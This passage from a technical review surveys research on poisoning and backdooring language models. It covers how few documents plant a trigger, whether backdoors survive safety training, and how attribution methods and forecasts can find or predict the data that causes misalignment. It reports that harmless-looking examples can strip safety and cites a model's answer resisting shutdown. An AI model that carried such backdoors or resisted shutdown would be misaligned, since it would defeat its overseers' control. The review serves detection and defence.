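Real backdoors have a sharper threshold than this formula, since 100 documents were too few to create one but 250 were enough. But the formula shows that the effect depends on the ratio of bad examples to directly competing ones. The share of bad examples in the whole dataset is a good substitute for that ratio only when the competing examples grow along with the rest of the data.

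Qi and colleagues' paper includes a small test of this idea. They combined 100 harmful examples with 100 refusals and added a trigger to only the harmful ones. The resulting model gave worst-scoring answers 63.3% of the time with the trigger and 4.2% without it. In the similar mixture without a trigger, the rate was 23.0%. The trigger separated the two sets of examples, so the refusals protected the model on ordinary prompts but much less on prompts with the trigger.

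A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of the data, such as its format. *Conditional misalignment* used a dataset in which 90 answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler and about 3,000 were harmless. The questions for those 90 answers, about 3% of the total, all asked for the same unusual format. When a test question asked for that format, GPT-4.1 gave Hitler as its name 31% of the time. When the question didn't ask for it, the researchers saw no unusual behavior.

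For behavior changes that need no trigger, the share of bad examples in pretraining predicts the effect better than the number does. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested text that favored one company over a competitor, mixed in at 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of tokens. The models ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the amount of training data grew in proportion. At a given share, the largest model therefore saw 20 times as many biased tokens as the smallest, yet the shift in preference was roughly the same, particularly at the higher shares. The competition account predicts this result, because ordinary web text about the companies would also have grown 20-fold. However, the biased text came from only 40 short passages for each pair of companies, and repeating them more often may have added little.

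Competition could also explain why a fine-tuning set needed 25% to 75% bad answers to cause misalignment on ordinary questions. It could explain, too, why millions of documents about misbehaving AI, making up 1% of the training data, barely changed a base model, even though 250 documents can plant a backdoor. These experiments differ in many other ways, so they support this explanation only weakly.

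This account would be wrong if a backdoor needed proportionally more bad documents as clean data grew, even though the clean data never contained the trigger. It would also be wrong if a fixed number of bad examples kept changing a general disposition while the number of directly contrary examples grew a hundredfold. The dilution experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* comes close to the second case, but the summaries and mathematics problems it added were not directly contrary examples, because they did not show the model refusing anything.

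### Does later training remove the effect?

Later training can remove a planted behavior, most easily when the developer knows what to look for. Souly and colleagues trained a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 examples of German questions answered in English, after which it switched to German in response to the trigger less than 30% of the time. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, whose backdoor came from pretraining. They did not test anything like the full post-training of a commercial assistant.

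Canale also planted a backdoor in the Qwen2.5 models and tested whether safety training removed it. When the trigger was known and included in the safety examples, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. Safety training without the trigger left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes.

Training on unrelated data can also weaken a backdoor, which the simple formula does not predict. When Souly and colleagues put all the bad fine-tuning examples first, a long period of training on harmless data eventually brought the attack success rate close to zero. The same kind of data had little effect when it was mixed with the bad examples, perhaps because the model was trained on new bad examples before it could forget the old ones. Clean pretraining also weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly.

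Evidence on whether larger models keep such effects longer is mixed. In the experiment on company preferences, fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety data left about 40% of the shift in the smallest model and less than 15% in larger ones. But Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models. The results may differ because the company preference had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning could act on it directly. Another difference is that Graf and colleagues introduced the preference in pretraining, whereas Hubinger and colleagues introduced the backdoors in fine-tuning.

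Whether a backdoor survives later training also depends on what it makes the model do. In work by Zhang and colleagues, backdoors that produced gibberish survived fine-tuning and preference training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Standard safety data contains many refusals of harmful requests, which directly counteract backdoors that unlock harmful answers, but few examples that would discourage gibberish after a trigger.

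## Can attribution methods find the examples that do the damage?

Training data attribution can find examples that do a disproportionate amount of damage, and a model retrained without them is usually somewhat safer. In one experiment, sets of bad advice of equal size produced misalignment rates about 40 percentage points apart, a difference that dose curves miss because they treat all bad examples as interchangeable. However, attribution scores mostly rank examples and don't predict how much a model's behavior will change. Many of the methods also need a model that already misbehaves.

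### From one example to a change in behavior

The direct way to measure the effect of one example is to retrain the model without it. Measuring every example in a set of 6,000 this way would take 6,000 training runs. An influence function estimates this effect from a single trained model. Anthropic describes the question as how the model would change if the dataset contained an extra copy of the example.

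Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize L(θ), the average loss over N examples. Now give example m a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimize L(θ) + εℓₘ(θ), where ℓₘ is the loss on that example, and the minimum would move slightly. At any minimum, the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) is zero, so at the new one:

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓₘ(θ) = 0

The first term was zero at θ*. Close to θ*, it is approximately H(θ − θ*), where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how quickly each slope changes as each parameter moves. Solving for the shift in the parameters gives:

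θ − θ* ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓₘ(θ*)

Let φ be a number that measures the behavior, such as the log-probability of a particular harmful answer. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of φ gives the change in the behavior, and dividing by ε gives the influence:

Influence of m on φ = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓₘ

The vector −∇ℓₘ is the direction in which a gradient step on the example would move the parameters. H⁻¹ shrinks that movement in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, and ∇φ converts the resulting movement into a change in behavior. If the influence is positive, giving the example more weight strengthens the behavior. Each example normally has a weight of 1/N, so removing it means setting ε to −1/N.

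### An example with two parameters

A hypothetical model has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The first sets its tendency to give bad advice on ordinary questions, and the second sets the same tendency on a rare kind of question. The training set has 90 ordinary examples, of which 9 are bad, and 10 rare ones, of which 5 are bad. The loss on an example is half the squared difference between the relevant parameter and a target, which is 1 for bad examples and 0 for good ones. Training sets each parameter to the average of its targets, so *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5. The behavior φ is defined as *a* + *b*.

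| | Bad ordinary example | Bad rare example |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of its loss | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Entry in H for its parameter | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Influence on φ | 1 | 5 |
| Predicted change in φ after removal | −0.010 | −0.050 |
| Actual change in φ after removal | −0.010 | −0.056 |

The ordinary example has the larger gradient, but 90 examples constrain *a* and only 10 constrain *b*, so the rare example has five times the influence. The same competition between examples would explain why a few bad documents can plant a backdoor in a model trained on a huge dataset.

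Adding up these scores gives the wrong effect for a group of examples. The scores for all five bad rare examples add up to a drop of 0.25 in φ, but removing all five lowers φ by 0.5, because *b* falls to zero. The first removal lowers *b* by 0.056 and the last by 0.167, because fewer examples determine the parameter by then. The sum can also be too large. If a behavior appears only when two particular examples are both in the data, removing either one eliminates it, so each is credited with the whole effect and the sum is twice the true value.

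### Cheaper approximations

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have 49 quintillion entries. EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) makes the calculation feasible by treating each layer separately and approximating its part of H with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvature along each main direction. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of H has about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have about 17 million entries each.

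Gradient similarity leaves out H altogether. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, derive it from a single training step. A step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z). To a first approximation, the loss on another text z′ then falls by:

η∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

If z′ is a harmful answer, a large product means training on z makes that answer more probable. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up these products over several copies of the model saved during training. Many later methods use only one copy. They also divide each product by the lengths of the gradients, because raw products tend to be larger for short texts.

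In the two-parameter example, gradient similarity gives the ordinary example a score of 0.9 and the rare one 0.5, which is the wrong order. The error seems to matter less in real models, and in the experiments below, gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC.

### The first use on large language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way was an image model with 300 million. EK-FAC, the method they used to approximate the Hessian H, was about as accurate as the older iterative method and orders of magnitude faster.

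One test case was an assistant that refused to consent to being shut down and said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction novel in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Another described a man struggling to survive in the desert. The novel's high score is consistent with the idea that stories about machines shape how AI assistants behave, but it doesn't by itself show that the answer would change if the novel were missing from the training data.

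A few passages had far more influence than the rest, but the total influence was spread over many, so removing a handful would probably change little. A surprising limitation of the scores was that a passage's influence fell almost to zero when Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of its key phrases.

Influence functions often disagree with actual retraining. According to Bau Lab's course page *Importance of training data points*, Bae and colleagues found that three of several components caused most of the disagreement. They concluded that influence functions estimate something narrower, namely how the model would change if it were nudged toward or away from an example while staying close to its current outputs and parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect the method to miss large reorganizations inside a model during training. They also studied only pretrained models, so their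 scores don't cover fine-tuning, and searched only part of the pretraining data.

### Which bad advice does the most harm?

The best test of a ranking is to remove the top examples, retrain the model and measure how its behavior changes. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* retrained the model 12 times on each filtered dataset. It fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 wrong or unsafe answers about careers, and repeated the experiment with advice on cars and education. Each model then answered 44 open-ended questions, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 9. Answers that scored below 3 counted as misaligned.

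A misalignment rate has no gradient, so the researchers needed a substitute for φ. They sampled ten answers to each question from the misaligned model and weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its score was from the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers then get weights of opposite sign, which cancels out what they have in common, such as being in English.

The table shows the results for career advice. WildGuard is a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers.

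| 20% of examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The least influential answers were also bad advice, but removing them made the model worse, probably because they had diluted the more damaging ones. The researchers used the same 44 questions to calculate influence and to test the models, which could have made the rankings look better than they are. When they calculated influence from only half the questions, the rankings worked about as well on the full set.

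The most influential answers were often absurd. One told a person returning to work after three years away to claim they had been undercover for an intelligence agency. Another told a paralegal who wanted to learn programming to study outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. A typical answer at the other end of the ranking recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence correlated moderately with a model's ratings of how wrong and how overconfident each answer was, but selecting examples by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. An example's length and loss were of little use for finding influential examples. Subtle errors did slightly more harm than obvious ones in GPT-4o, so obvious wrongness is not a reliable guide either.

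The researchers also trained on small parts of the data. A random 5%, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set. A single pass over 1% was too little. But when they repeated the data to keep the number of training steps constant, the most influential 1% restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% caused almost none.

This redundancy makes it hard to predict the effect of a group of examples from the effects of single ones. If 295 bad answers do as much damage as 5,900, removing any one of the 5,900 changes almost nothing. Adding up the effects of these single removals gives a very small total, even though removing all the bad answers would prevent the misalignment.

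The researchers also sorted the examples by influence and trained separate models on each tenth, to check the middle of the ranking as well as the ends. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and training on the least influential tenth gave one about 20 points lower. In between, the rate generally fell as influence fell, though not at every step. Every set had about 590 examples, all of them bad, so a forecast based on the share or number of bad examples would have been the same for each.

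Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples also learned the narrow task less well. They gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set. This may be part of the reason they were less misaligned in general.

### Finding bad examples and finding influential ones

The method that best detects bad examples may not be the best one for filtering them out. The researchers mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and compared EK-FAC with WildGuard. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But when each method removed 20% of the data, the models trained on the data filtered with EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned.

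All the examples that WildGuard removed were bad, compared with 96% of those that EK-FAC removed, so the bad share after filtering was 37.5% with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC. Filtering with EK-FAC still produced a slightly better model, because it removed more of the examples that did the damage, but WildGuard was nearly as useful in this mixture.

The advantage could disappear at small shares. A filter that removes 20% of the data can choose among the bad examples when half of the data is bad, but it first has to find them when only 1% is bad. The next table shows the percentage of bad examples that a filter would catch at several of the AUROC values reported in this section. It assumes that 1% of the dataset is bad and that the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width.

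| AUROC | Filter removes 1% of the data | Filter removes 20% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.604 | 2.5% | 32% |
| 0.865 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.917 | 31% | 86% |
| 0.9998 | 95% | Nearly 100% |

With an AUROC of 0.917, attribution would have to remove a fifth of the dataset to catch 86% of the bad examples, and about 96% of the removed examples would be harmless. If a content classifier can recognize the bad examples, it is probably the better first filter when they are this rare. Attribution is most useful when the damaging examples look harmless.

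Rankings also transfer only partly between models. When the researchers trained the same model twice with different random seeds, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from a Qwen or Llama model still helped, but generally less than using OLMo's own scores. Correlations weren't clearly higher between models from the same family than between models from different families.

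### Damage from harmless-looking data

He et al. showed in 2024 that fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety without containing anything harmful. They started with Alpaca and Dolly, two common instruction datasets, and removed explicitly harmful examples. They then selected the 100 remaining examples most similar to ten answers that helped with illegal activities, once by comparing the model's internal activations and once by comparing gradients. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on each selection and tested it on 520 harmful requests.

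| Training data | Attack success rate, Alpaca | Attack success rate, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 selected by activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 selected by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

For comparison, fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples gave a rate of 65.8%. The best selections from Alpaca therefore did as much damage as explicitly harmful data, although a content filter would have flagged none of them. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems, and even randomly chosen mathematics data did more damage than random examples from the general datasets.

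The activation method compared examples only with harmful answers, but the gradient method needed safe answers as well to rank examples properly. With gradient similarity to harmful answers alone, the bottom 100 examples from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 53.1% and the top 100 gave 46.6%. In Dolly, the bottom 100 gave 47.9% and the top 100 gave 4.9%. The top 100 should have given the higher rate in both datasets. When He and colleagues also subtracted each example's similarity to refusals of the same requests, the top 100 from Alpaca gave 66.5% and the bottom 100 gave 3.8%.

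They suspect that other factors distorted the one-sided scores. A harmful answer shares much with any helpful answer, such as its format and fluency, and subtracting the refusals probably removes some of the effect of these shared features. The opposite weighting of aligned and misaligned answers in the experiments on bad advice serves the same purpose.

### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, made gradient similarity efficient enough to use on a full post-training dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and stores them in heavily compressed form. It processed the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

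The researchers first tested whether the method could connect insecure code to the broad misbehavior it causes. For two models that had become misaligned after training on such code, they collected clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by how similar their gradients were to those of the misaligned answers.

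| Model used for scoring | AUROC before fine-tuning on insecure code | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

The result for the misaligned Mistral model is strong evidence of a connection, because the two kinds of code look very similar and the answers had nothing to do with code. But before fine-tuning, the scores were close to chance for Qwen and slightly worse than chance for Mistral, so using this method to screen the data in advance would have revealed almost nothing.

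The scores also depended on which model had written the misaligned answers. When the misaligned Mistral model scored the code against Qwen's answers, the AUROC was still 0.832. When the Qwen model scored it against Mistral's answers, the AUROC was 0.247, so the method ranked secure code as more dangerous than insecure code in about three quarters of the comparisons.

Screening for a general loss of safety worked better. Reddy and colleagues scored the Tulu 3 examples with a small, ordinary Qwen model, using a public collection of 43,469 unsafe answers as the target. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and called the remaining data SafeTulu. The next table shows how often GCG, the automated jailbreak attack, succeeded after fine-tuning on each version of the data.

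| Data removed from Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Worst 20% according to a judge model | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Top 20% with He and colleagues' criterion | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| Top 20% with SimpleLoRIF (SafeTulu) | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

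The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is a relative figure for the Qwen model, whose rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also gave the lowest rates against an attack that spreads a harmful request over several conversation turns, though the improvements were smaller. The models' other abilities mostly stayed about the same.

SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers. This one-sided approach failed when He and colleagues used it with gradients. It may have worked for SimpleLoRIF because the method uses the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens, or because it groups the unsafe answers instead of averaging them all. Reddy and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, so it is unclear when a gradient ranking needs safe answers for comparison.

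Removing too much data erased the benefit. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell from 38.0% with no data removed to 35.0% with 5% removed, 33.7% with 10% and 30.3% with 20%, then rose to 39.0% with 40%. One likely reason is that the filter also removed examples that teach safe behavior. When set to remove 20% of the data, it removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources of safety training data, and at least some of these were refusals of harmful requests.

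The removed examples offer some clues about what weakens safety. Among the mathematics examples from one source, those with Python error messages were 1.7 times as common in the removed data as in the rest. Simple requests to write a Python function were similarly overrepresented among the examples removed from another source. Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct tasks may reinforce a habit of immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns are only correlations.

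### Using activations instead of gradients

An ordinary influence function estimates how training examples affected one particular answer, including details unrelated to the harm. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe an answer in which a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. The ordinary influence function linked this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. When Kowal and colleagues instead calculated influence on the model's activation along a direction that represents "evil", they found data about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

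In the formula, Concept Influence replaces φ with the activation along the chosen direction. It still needs H and the gradients, so it is as slow as the standard method. Replacing H with the identity matrix and simplifying further gives two faster methods, projection difference and the vector filter. Projection difference compares each training answer with the model's own answer to the same question. The vector filter measures only how far a training example's activations point along the direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

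Kowal and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets that were half harmless and half bad. They removed or kept the top-ranked examples and then retrained the model. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The fast methods did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on mathematics solutions with deliberate mistakes. The top-ranked examples again had a much stronger effect than the full mixture. A model trained on the full insecure-code dataset scored about 1 out of 100 for evil, while one trained on a small set of its top-ranked examples scored about ten times higher.

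They also tested a real dataset, OpenAssistant. Volunteers wrote its conversations, and about 2% to 3% of the data is toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67. Some of the improvement in safety may come from training on 95% less data.

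### Tracing a fault in preference training

Most tests of attribution methods use datasets to which researchers have deliberately added bad examples. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) also note in *DATE-LM* that evaluation of these methods for language models still has critical gaps. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a more realistic test because it investigates a fault that arose by accident.

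After preference training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction. It always refused a plain request to write a false message about a competitor, but it complied 95% of the time when the request included "no more than 50 words". Before preference training, it had refused both versions.

Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts with this pattern. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer. They then averaged these differences into one direction. For each training example, they computed the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected answers, and they ranked the examples by how closely this difference matched the direction.

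In the highest-ranked examples, the preferred answer complied with an offensive request and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 of the 378,000 examples, about 8%, and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those examples instead reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing all examples involving the four most problematic models reduced the behavior by 84%.

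This method did better than gradient similarity or a judge model that rated toxicity when 30,000 examples were removed, but both did better than it when only a few were removed. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 once the direction was available, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge. Removing or relabeling the examples also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

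### When related text does no damage

An example can closely match a harmful direction without causing the harm. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features in four open models that, when strengthened, made the models give misaligned answers. These features were similar to the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly, which included stories about villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces.

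Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after a language model had cleaned them up and written a matching question for each. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When that model was instead fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, its misalignment rate was 10.4%, with less than 10% incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random documents gave 4.0%. The documents' subject matter therefore contributed to the misalignment, but only when the text was written as an assistant's answers or in a language model's style.

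These experiments show that a ranking based on activations needs to be tested by retraining before anyone treats the top documents as the cause. The experiments used fine-tuning on finished assistants, so they don't show what would happen if a developer removed the documents from pretraining.

### What do the scores forecast?

An attribution score can help forecast the effects of a training run only if it is available before the run. Several of the methods above do not meet this condition.

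| Method | What it needs before scoring |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* | The misaligned model |
| Insecure-code test by Reddy and colleagues | The misaligned model and its bad answers |
| Activation differences by Goodfire | The model before and after training |
| Gradient similarity by He and colleagues | The model before fine-tuning, ten harmful answers and matching refusals |
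| SafeTulu | Any small model and a collection of unsafe answers |
| Vector filter by Kowal and colleagues | The model before fine-tuning and a direction for the trait |

A developer who has trained a faulty model can still use the first three to find the responsible data, remove it and train again. The other three can be used to predict a harm before the first run, but only if examples of that harm or a direction for it already exist. None of them would reveal an unexpected kind of misbehavior.

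Predicting the size of an effect is harder than ranking examples. SafeTulu removed the same examples for every model, but the attack success rate fell by 10.7, 7.7, 7.0 and 4.7 percentage points in the four models. Removing 40% of the data was also worse than removing 20%, which could not be predicted from the ranking. If the additional examples had positive scores, adding up the scores would have predicted a further improvement. Reddy and colleagues designed their scores only to rank examples, not to estimate how much the loss would change.

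A developer could calibrate the scores by removing several different amounts of data, retraining the model each time and measuring the result. They could then interpolate between those amounts for the same model, dataset and test. Applying the calibration to a larger model would be risky, because the ranking of examples and the size of the effect can both change between models.

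## Can misalignment be forecast before training?

Researchers can predict before training, with better-than-chance accuracy, whether a fine-tuning dataset will make a given kind of misbehavior more common. The best-tested method combines a language model's reading of the data with the results of earlier fine-tuning runs. Frontier models do little better than chance when given only the data and asked for a prediction. Methods that use a model's activations or gradients are good at ranking data by risk but poor at predicting how much the behavior will change. Almost none of this evidence comes from datasets with less than 10% harmful data.

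### A benchmark for forecasts

Chen, Lee and colleagues built the largest test of such forecasts. It has more than 5,000 questions, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as sycophancy, deception or excessive refusal. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common.

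Ten of the datasets each show one failure in one field. In one, an assistant answers finance questions with confident predictions and never mentions uncertainty. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that contained the failure but would probably not be flagged by a safety reviewer. Six more datasets contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 consist of real conversations from two post-training datasets, Dolci and UltraChat, with bad examples mixed in at shares of 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%.

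To find out what actually happened, they fine-tuned the models and compared their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode before and after, with 20 samples per question. A failure counts as having emerged only if the rise in misaligned answers passes two tests. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the same questions before and after, must show an increase with *p* below 0.05. With 200 questions, a rise of half a percentage point can pass that test, so the average rise must also exceed a threshold:

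τ = μ + Kσ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same model after fine-tuning on each of the six harmless datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless runs would exceed the threshold by chance. If harmless fine-tuning raised a model's sycophancy rate by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K were 2, the threshold would be 1 point, so a rise of 1.2 points would count.

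A positive label can therefore reflect a small change. Of the positive cases outside the harmless datasets, 15% involved a rise of less than one percentage point. The main result was nearly the same when Chen and colleagues excluded the smallest changes.

The forecaster was trained on 2,336 cases involving the 12 weaker models, then tested on 426 cases that paired the five most capable models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with nine datasets held out of training. This imitates the situation of a developer who has results for older models and wants to know what new data will do to a stronger one.

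### Four signals and a regression

The forecaster uses four signals, all available before the target model trains on the new dataset.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (α) | How often this failure emerged in the training cases | +0.96 |
| Coherence (γ) | How coherently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure | −0.50 |
| Broad spillover (B) | The dataset's highest coherence score for any failure | +2.40 |
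| Susceptibility (b) | How often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning | −0.19 |

Two language models produce the coherence score. GPT-5 explores the dataset with search and sampling tools, typically reading 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples, and writes a short report on any patterns that might corrupt a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the examples and gives a score from 0 to 100 for each failure. The forecaster averages five such scores for each failure.

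A logistic regression turns the four signals into a probability *p*:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each signal is measured in standard deviations above or below its average in the training cases. If all four are average, *p* is 12%. Coherence and broad spillover nearly always rise together. If both are one standard deviation above average, *p* is 48%. *p* rises to 71% if the base rate is also one standard deviation above average, or falls to 26% if the base rate is one below.

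Broad spillover is the maximum of the coherence scores, so the two signals carry almost the same information, and the forecaster did just as well without coherence. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that coherently bad data is safer. The large weight on broad spillover fits what researchers know about emergent misalignment, since a dataset that strongly teaches one failure tends to cause others too.

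### How good are the forecasts?

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the failure emerged and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the failure emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't. Unlike AUROC, the Brier score penalizes probabilities that are too high or too low.

Chen and colleagues compare their scores with 0.25, which is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. That is too easy a baseline, because only about 22% of the test cases were positive. Always answering 22% gives:

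0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² = 0.172

A developer would not know the test rate in advance, but always predicting 24.6%, the share of training cases that were positive, would have scored about the same.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 22% | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| Target model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 | |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48–0.65 | |
| Open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 | 0.165 |
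| Base rate of the failure mode alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Frontier models shown results from weaker models on the same data | 0.72–0.76 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Four signals with logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The four-signal forecaster's Brier score is 22% lower than the fair baseline's. This is a moderate improvement, and half of it comes from knowing how common each failure mode is. Given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so inaccurate that assigning every case a 22% probability would have scored better. Part of the reason may be that the prompted models knew the rule for a positive label but not the numerical threshold, while the regression had learned from labels that already reflected the threshold.

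Within a single failure mode, the base rate is the same for every dataset, so it can't help a developer choose between them, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. The full forecaster reached about 0.79 on the same comparison, which is the best evidence that reading the data improves the forecast.

The forecaster is much weaker at predicting differences between models. Three of its signals don't depend on the target model, and the fourth has a small weight, so it gives nearly the same forecast for every model trained on a given dataset. But models differ a lot. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments, for example, the severity of misalignment correlated with model size at 0.67. Chen and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the variation in their training outcomes comes from particular combinations of model and dataset, though this figure includes label noise.

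### Do the forecasts respond to the share of bad data?

The share of sycophantic examples in the UltraChat datasets is 0%, 10%, 25% or 50%. The forecaster's Brier score barely changed across this range, and the fraction of failures that emerged rose slightly.

This shows that the forecasts were about equally accurate at every share, but not that the forecaster took the share into account. When outcomes hardly change with the share, a forecaster that ignores it will also have a steady Brier score. The outcome measures may also have hidden an effect of the share, because a rise of 2 percentage points and a rise of 30 can both count as one positive, and the published rate combines sycophancy with the other failure modes. These runs covered only two to four of the five held-out models.

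The regression also has no direct measure of dose, the share of bad examples in a dataset. Gemini scored each dataset separately for dose, but the final forecaster uses only the coherence score. Dose can therefore affect the forecast only by changing the report or the coherence score that Gemini bases on the report.

The benchmark includes no harmful shares between 0% and 10%, where the forecaster would probably struggle. If 1% of a 1,000-example dataset is bad, a random sample of 150 examples contains an average of 1.5 of the ten bad ones and misses all of them about 20% of the time. GPT-5 can also search the whole dataset, but the search has to target the right kind of content, and in the targeted datasets the bad answers had already passed a safety check.

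### Filtering data with the forecasts

A useful forecast should help a developer fix the data. Chen and colleagues gave a classifier the forecast and the reasoning behind it, and asked it to remove examples that showed a predicted failure. In a test mixture, the classifier caught 21% of the sandbagging examples (deliberately poor work) with the forecast, up from 2% without it. More than a third of that gain might come from better instructions, since the classifier caught 9% when given a more neutrally worded prompt without the forecast.

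They then filtered out 244 of 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations and fine-tuned several models on the rest. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failure modes.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | 244 random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
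| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped in all three models, but random removal worked better for GPT-4.1. The effects were small because UltraChat contains little to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5-4B and 59% in Nemotron.

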